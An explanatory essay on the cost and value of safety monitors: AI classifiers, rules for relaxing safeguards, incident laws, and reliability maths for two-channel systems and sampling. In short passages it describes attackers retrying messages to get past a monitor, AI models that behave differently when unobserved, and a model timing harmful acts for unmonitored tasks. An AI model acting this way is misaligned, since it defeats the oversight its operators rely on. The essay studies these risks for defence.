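Classifiers now need much less computing. In early 2025, Anthropic described classifiers that check requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. These classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A version Anthropic described in January 2026 added about 1 per cent to the computing and had a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. Per million harmless requests, wrong refusals fell from roughly 3,800 to 500.

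Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A cheap probe, which reads signals the model has already computed, screens every conversation, and a more expensive classifier examines only those that the probe flags. Suppose the probe adds 0.1 per cent to the cost of a conversation, the classifier adds 20 per cent, and the probe flags one conversation in 20. The average cost is then

0.1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.1 per cent.

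The probe can raise many false alarms because the classifier corrects them, but nothing catches a harmful request that the probe misses. Anthropic's search for incidents worked the same way, and Claude read only about 2 per cent of the 481 million transcripts.

An average rate of wrong refusals can hide a heavy burden on a few users, such as biologists and security researchers, who are far more likely to be wrongly refused than someone who wants a recipe. According to the Haiku 4.5 system card, the model by itself properly handled 88.9 per cent of legitimate programming requests that touch on security. Extra safety instructions raised its refusals of malicious requests from 69.4 to 96.3 per cent, but lowered the share of legitimate requests it handled properly to 81.5 per cent. After Anthropic revised the instructions, the model refused 99.2 per cent of malicious requests and properly handled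 87.7 per cent of legitimate ones. As with the runtime checks in eBPF, redesigning the safeguard removed most of the drawback that might have been a reason to drop it.

### Rules for relaxing a safeguard

Companies can also exempt such users from some safeguards. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Haiku 4.5 allowed the company to give trusted users a model with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals access to models that refuse fewer requests in their field.

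Exempting some users from a classifier assumes that only vetted people will use the exemption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how that assumption can fail. Anthropic had let contractors who help train and test its models work without its biological classifiers. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models for purposes outside their work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no classifier to block biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the model itself or customer data. But a company that removes a classifier for some users needs another monitor to detect when the wrong people are using their access.

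The three leading companies' published rules are more specific about adding safeguards than about withdrawing them:

| Company | When it adds safeguards | When it may relax them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous capability | If later tests show that the model is below the threshold |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Before release at the High level, and already during development at the Critical level | If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
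| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level | After a review of a revised safety case |

Anthropic's condition is closest to the reasoning of an engineer with a proof. It applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could not rule out the dangerous capability. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards after more tests. In February 2026 it adopted a new version of the policy that relies more on risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These reports give the company a regular occasion to reconsider earlier conclusions that a model lacked a dangerous capability, as people find new ways to use the model.

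OpenAI's condition differs in kind, because a competitor's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer. The argument, similar to ARIA's reason for giving up on physical gatekeepers, is that a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can use another model instead. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. So far the framework has mostly led to more protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

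Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before general release and allows for changes when monitoring in use shows they are needed. A company that stopped monitoring would therefore lose its main source of evidence for tightening a safeguard, but it would still receive evidence for relaxing one, such as complaints about wrong refusals.

### Laws that depend on noticing incidents

Some laws make it harder to go without monitoring, though few require a particular monitor. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026.

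The Act's post-market rules go further for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. Providers must systematically collect data on how these systems perform throughout their lives and must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

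Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

These deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident. A developer that watches its models closely will have more to report than one that doesn't, so the laws could discourage monitoring unless regulators also ask how a company looks for incidents. The data-collection duty in the EU's high-risk rules avoids this problem, because a provider can breach it before any incident occurs.

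The murder tip would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, where the definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The public knows about many less serious cases only because companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme from September 2026, began with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

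## Calculating what a monitor still adds once a proof exists

To estimate how much protection a monitor still adds alongside a proof, a team needs the chance that the proof does not apply to the running system and the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor fails to act. Under certain conditions, the team can multiply the two.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out those conditions. They started from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two *channels*, separate systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Its target was at most one failure in 1,000 *demands*, occasions on which the reactor has to shut down. The other channel is hard-wired and so simple that it may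 have no design faults at all, which makes it "possibly perfect". The theorem is:

chance that both channels fail on a demand ≤ pA × pB

Here pA is the chance that the fallible channel fails on a demand, and pB is the chance that the other channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

On the pump, the proved controller is the possibly perfect channel and the float switch is the fallible one. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof doesn't apply, and the switch sticks on 5 per cent of the occasions when the water gets too high. Without the switch, the chance of a flood on each such occasion could be as high as 1 in 1,000. With it, the bound is:

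0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

This is an average over two possibilities. If the proof applies, the controller never fails. If it doesn't, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the controller fails every time the switch does. Over 20,000 demands, there is a 99.9 per cent chance of no floods and a 0.1 per cent chance of up to about 1,000.

### Why multiplying is legitimate here

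Multiplying two ordinary failure rates usually gives a result that is too low, because the same situations tend to be hard for both systems. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and two programs each fail on 10 per cent of the hard ones and none of the others. Each program fails on 1 demand in 1,000, so multiplying suggests that both fail on one in a million. But even if their failures on hard demands are unrelated, both fail on:

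0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

That is 100 times as often. Real programs show the same tendency. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but failed together far more often than independent programs would.

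Imperfection, by contrast, does not vary from one demand to the next. If the pump's proof rests on a false assumption, it does so on easy and hard demands alike, so a stuck float switch is no evidence of whether the proof applies. The engineers can therefore multiply the chance that the switch fails by the chance that the proof does not apply. An imperfect controller may still fail on the same demands as the switch, but the calculation already assumes that it always does.

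A controller with a valid proof is still imperfect if the specification is wrong, so pB has to include the chance of errors in the specification, the environment assumptions and the trusted computing base. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly analysed software. With the same float switch, those values give bounds of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000, so the bound depends heavily on a judgement of pB that nobody can check directly.

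An engineer's estimates of the two chances can also influence each other. If the float switch keeps sticking in tests, the engineer may doubt that the team understood the tank, and so doubt the proof too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues examine this difficulty further in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. One remedy is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An engineer who is 95 per cent sure of the figure for the switch and 90 per cent sure of the figure for the proof can be at least 85 per cent sure of the bound of 1 in 20,000.

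### A break-even rule

Whether the extra protection is worth its price depends on what a failure costs. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk of a monitored system by multiplying the rates of missed failures and false alarms by the cost of each. Comparing the system with and without its monitor, and including the monitor's running cost, leads to a simple rule. Keep the monitor when

q × d × L > c + f × h

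| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance of a harmful act per task, without the monitor | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| d | Share of harmful acts that the monitor stops in time | 0.9 |
| L | Loss from one harmful act | $10 million or $1,000 |
| c | Cost of running the monitor on one task | $0.01 |
| f | False alarms per task | 0.0005 |
| h | Harm from one false alarm | $1 |

The values are made up, although f matches the rate of wrong refusals Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers. We could get this q if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof doesn't apply and, in that case, the system committed one harmful act per 1,000 tasks.

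The monitor costs 0.01 + 0.0005 × 1 = $0.0105 per task. Its benefit depends on the loss:

$10 million loss: 0.000001 × 0.9 × 10,000,000 = $9 per task, so keep it
$1,000 loss: 0.000001 × 0.9 × 1,000 = $0.0009 per task, so remove it

The two sides are equal at a loss of about $11,700. The team can also use the rule to find how good its proof must be. With a $10 million loss, removing the monitor pays only if q is below about 1 in 860 million.

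The rule uses averages, so if a single $10 million loss would bankrupt a company, the company should enter a larger figure for L. The rule also needs a realistic value for h. On Ariane 501, the response to an error destroyed the rocket. Littlewood and Rushby describe a less extreme case, American Airlines flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

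If a false alarm does as much harm as the failure the monitor is meant to prevent, h equals L, and the monitor has to stop more failures than it raises false alarms. In the example, it would have to raise fewer than one false alarm in about 1.1 million tasks, instead of one in 2,000.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes scores for the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the useful operation it prevents. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports such scores for a camera-based aircraft landing system. Two monitors, one for conditions outside the system's intended range and one for unusual images, cut the hazard score from 0.202 to 0.127, with an availability loss of 0.275. The monitors are therefore worth having only if a unit of hazard is at least 3.7 times as bad as a unit of lost availability.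 That is plausible when the pilots can take over, but much less so if the aircraft has no other way to land.

### What a record without failures shows

The hardest value to estimate is q. If each task has a chance q of failing, the chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when q is 3/n. A team that has seen no failures in n tasks can therefore be 95 per cent confident that q is below about 3/n.

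Drug regulators use the same rule, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a side effect appears in none of a trial's 1,500 patients, it could still affect up to 1 patient in 500. The rule also applies to subgroups. A million tasks without a failure bound the failure rate at 3 in a million, but if only 300 of them involved bank transfers, the bound for transfers is 1 in 100.

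To justify removing the monitor when the loss is $10 million, the team would need about 2.6 billion tasks without a failure. Butler and Finelli consider an even harder case, an aircraft computer that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion 10-hour flights. Testing one computer would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 running at once. They conclude that testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

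Testing cannot establish that two systems fail independently either. In another of their examples, three versions of a program vote, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has only about an 8 per cent chance of revealing a joint failure. If the testers saw none and assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

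Past operation alone is also weak evidence of future reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only about even odds of running for another n without one. Evidence from before operation, such as a proof, improves those odds.

A proof also helps if the tests may resemble one another. A long run of successes could then provide little more evidence than a single success. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, for ordinary software, additional successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence in a reliability bound. This does not happen if the software may have no faults at all.

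Evidence from one setting carries over only partly to another. In a numerical example for self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, which give a confidence of 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9 per cent. Further driving in the old setting would add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is partly about whether the two settings are alike.

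### Failures that are not random

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will encounter, but an attacker chooses inputs that work. If one task in 10,000 comes from someone with a working attack, q is at least 1 in 10,000, however many random tests the system has passed.

Attackers can also lower d by trying different messages until one gets past the monitor. With a loss of $1,000 and q at 1 in 10,000, a monitor that stops 90 per cent of attacks saves $0.09 per task, far more than it costs. If attackers learn to evade it and it stops only 10 per cent, it saves $0.01, slightly less than it costs. The team then needs a better monitor or a limit on what the system can do, because the attacks will continue whether or not it keeps the current monitor.

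AI models that can tell when they are being tested or monitored create a similar problem. If such a model behaves differently once the monitor is off, a million harmless tasks under observation bound q only while the monitor is on, and the team needs a bound on q after the monitor is removed.

### When the proof and the monitor share an assumption

The bound of 1 in 20,000 relies on the float switch and the proof having nothing important in common. Suppose the team replaces the switch with a program that uses the controller's own level sensor, and that half of the 1 in 1,000 chance of the proof not applying comes from a faulty sensor. The program misses every flood that a faulty sensor causes, so the bound becomes:

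0.0005 + 0.0005 × 0.05 = 0.000525, or about 1 in 1,900

The monitor now cuts the bound roughly in half instead of by a factor of 20, and making the monitor more accurate would hardly lower the bound further. Littlewood and Rushby add a similar term for faults common to both channels. In their example, the fallible channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the other has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and common faults contribute 1 in 100,000. The total probability of failure is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from common faults.

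An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a problem of this kind. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier was in control, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the warning system suppressed that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The monitor therefore depended on the same mistaken judgement of the computers' health. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

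Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would reveal the problem early in the flight. More generally, they recommend monitoring properties taken from the system's safety case instead of the software's detailed requirements, which often contain the mistake.

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a machine-learning component and its monitor, according to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020). Engineers have to look for causes that could disable both, and for failures that could spread from one to the other. Using different suppliers or programming languages for the two does not guarantee independence. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a guard that relies on the main system's model of the world gives no protection when that model is wrong.

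Independence is especially doubtful when one language model monitors another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models are more alike. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so an alarm at every disagreement would expose nearly all the majority's mistakes. It would also go off for many correct answers. Both studies tested models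 on answering questions or making predictions, not on detecting harmful acts. Still, a team should measure how often its monitor misses the main model's actual failures before multiplying any failure rates.

### What the monitor's records are worth

The break-even rule counts only the losses that a monitor prevents directly. A monitor can also reveal that the proof doesn't apply, and that information may be worth more than the losses prevented directly. In the example with the $1,000 loss, one genuine catch would raise the estimate of q from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The monitor would then save about $0.90 per task, compared with its cost of $0.0105.

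Suppose the team runs the monitor for the first 5,000 tasks only, at a cost of about $52.50. If the proof doesn't apply, the chance of catching at least one harmful act is:

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.9)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 98.9 per cent

The team can then stop the system and repair it. Without this trial, the expected loss over the next million tasks is $1,000. The trial prevents nearly all of that loss for about $50, while monitoring all million tasks would cost $10,500. A short trial can therefore make sense even where permanent monitoring does not, although it can't reveal an assumption that becomes false later. The team would have to repeat the trial after a change of sensor, software version or type of user.

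Someone also has to investigate the alarms. Under the original estimates, there are about 556 false alarms for every genuine one, so staff may get used to dismissing them, as the Therac-25's operators did. The trial would produce two or three false alarms, few enough to examine properly.

The records have to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) use an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", nobody could tell how many were missed dangers. With the illustrative costs and the larger loss, the four errors could cost anywhere from $4, if all were false alarms, to $40 million, if all were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse data can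 lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

A successful intervention also hides what would have happened without it. If the monitor brakes and the car stops safely, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct the other outcome from data recorded before the intervention, often with a simulation. A monitor that only logs avoids this difficulty.

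A team with good records can also correct its estimate of the monitor's reliability. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how to update the estimated reliability of a safety barrier from its successes and failures in use. In a simple version, suppose the float switch stuck in 2 of 40 tests, or 5 per cent, and then in 12 of 60 real demands. The combined failure rate is 14 per cent, which weakens the bound for the pump from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 7,100. If the real demands differ from the tests, the team should give them more weight, which weakens the bound further.

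An update to the main system can make these figures outdated even if the monitor stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that updating a self-driving car's learned core changes which failures its safety subsystem has to handle. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of the old version's failures might catch a much smaller share of the new version's.

### Monitoring a sample

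Instead of removing a monitor, a team can apply it to a random share s of tasks. It then catches a single harmful act with a probability of s × d. If harmful acts happen k times, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − s × d)ᵏ

With d at 0.9, this gives:

| Share of tasks monitored | 1 harmful act | 10 harmful acts | 100 harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
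| 50% | 45% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As with the pump's readings, sampling can reveal a recurring fault but usually misses a single event. Even a recurring fault takes time to find. At a 1 per cent sampling rate, the monitor first catches a harmful act after an average of 111 have occurred. If each one costs $1,000, the team has lost about $110,000 by then.

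The formula assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If there are ten equally common kinds of act and the monitor catches every act of nine kinds but none of the tenth, d is still 0.9 on average, but the monitor will never catch the tenth kind, however often it is repeated. The team can look for such blind spots by having people review some of the tasks that the monitor passed.

Random sampling does not change the break-even calculation. Monitoring a tenth of tasks costs a tenth as much and prevents a tenth of the losses, so if the monitor is worth running on one task, it is worth running on all of them. Random sampling makes sense mainly when the team wants information, since it learns far more from the first few catches than from later ones, or when it lacks the computing or staff time to monitor everything.

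It is usually better to choose tasks by their risk. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's tasks involve payments, and these account for 90 per cent of the harmful acts. Among them, q is 90 times the average, and with a $1,000 loss the monitor saves:

0.00009 × 0.9 × 1,000 = $0.081 per task

That is almost eight times its cost, although monitoring every task would lose money. The team could monitor all the payments and a small random sample of everything else, in case it has misjudged where the risk lies. The random selection has to stay secret, because attackers or the model itself could save harmful acts for tasks they predict the monitor will skip.
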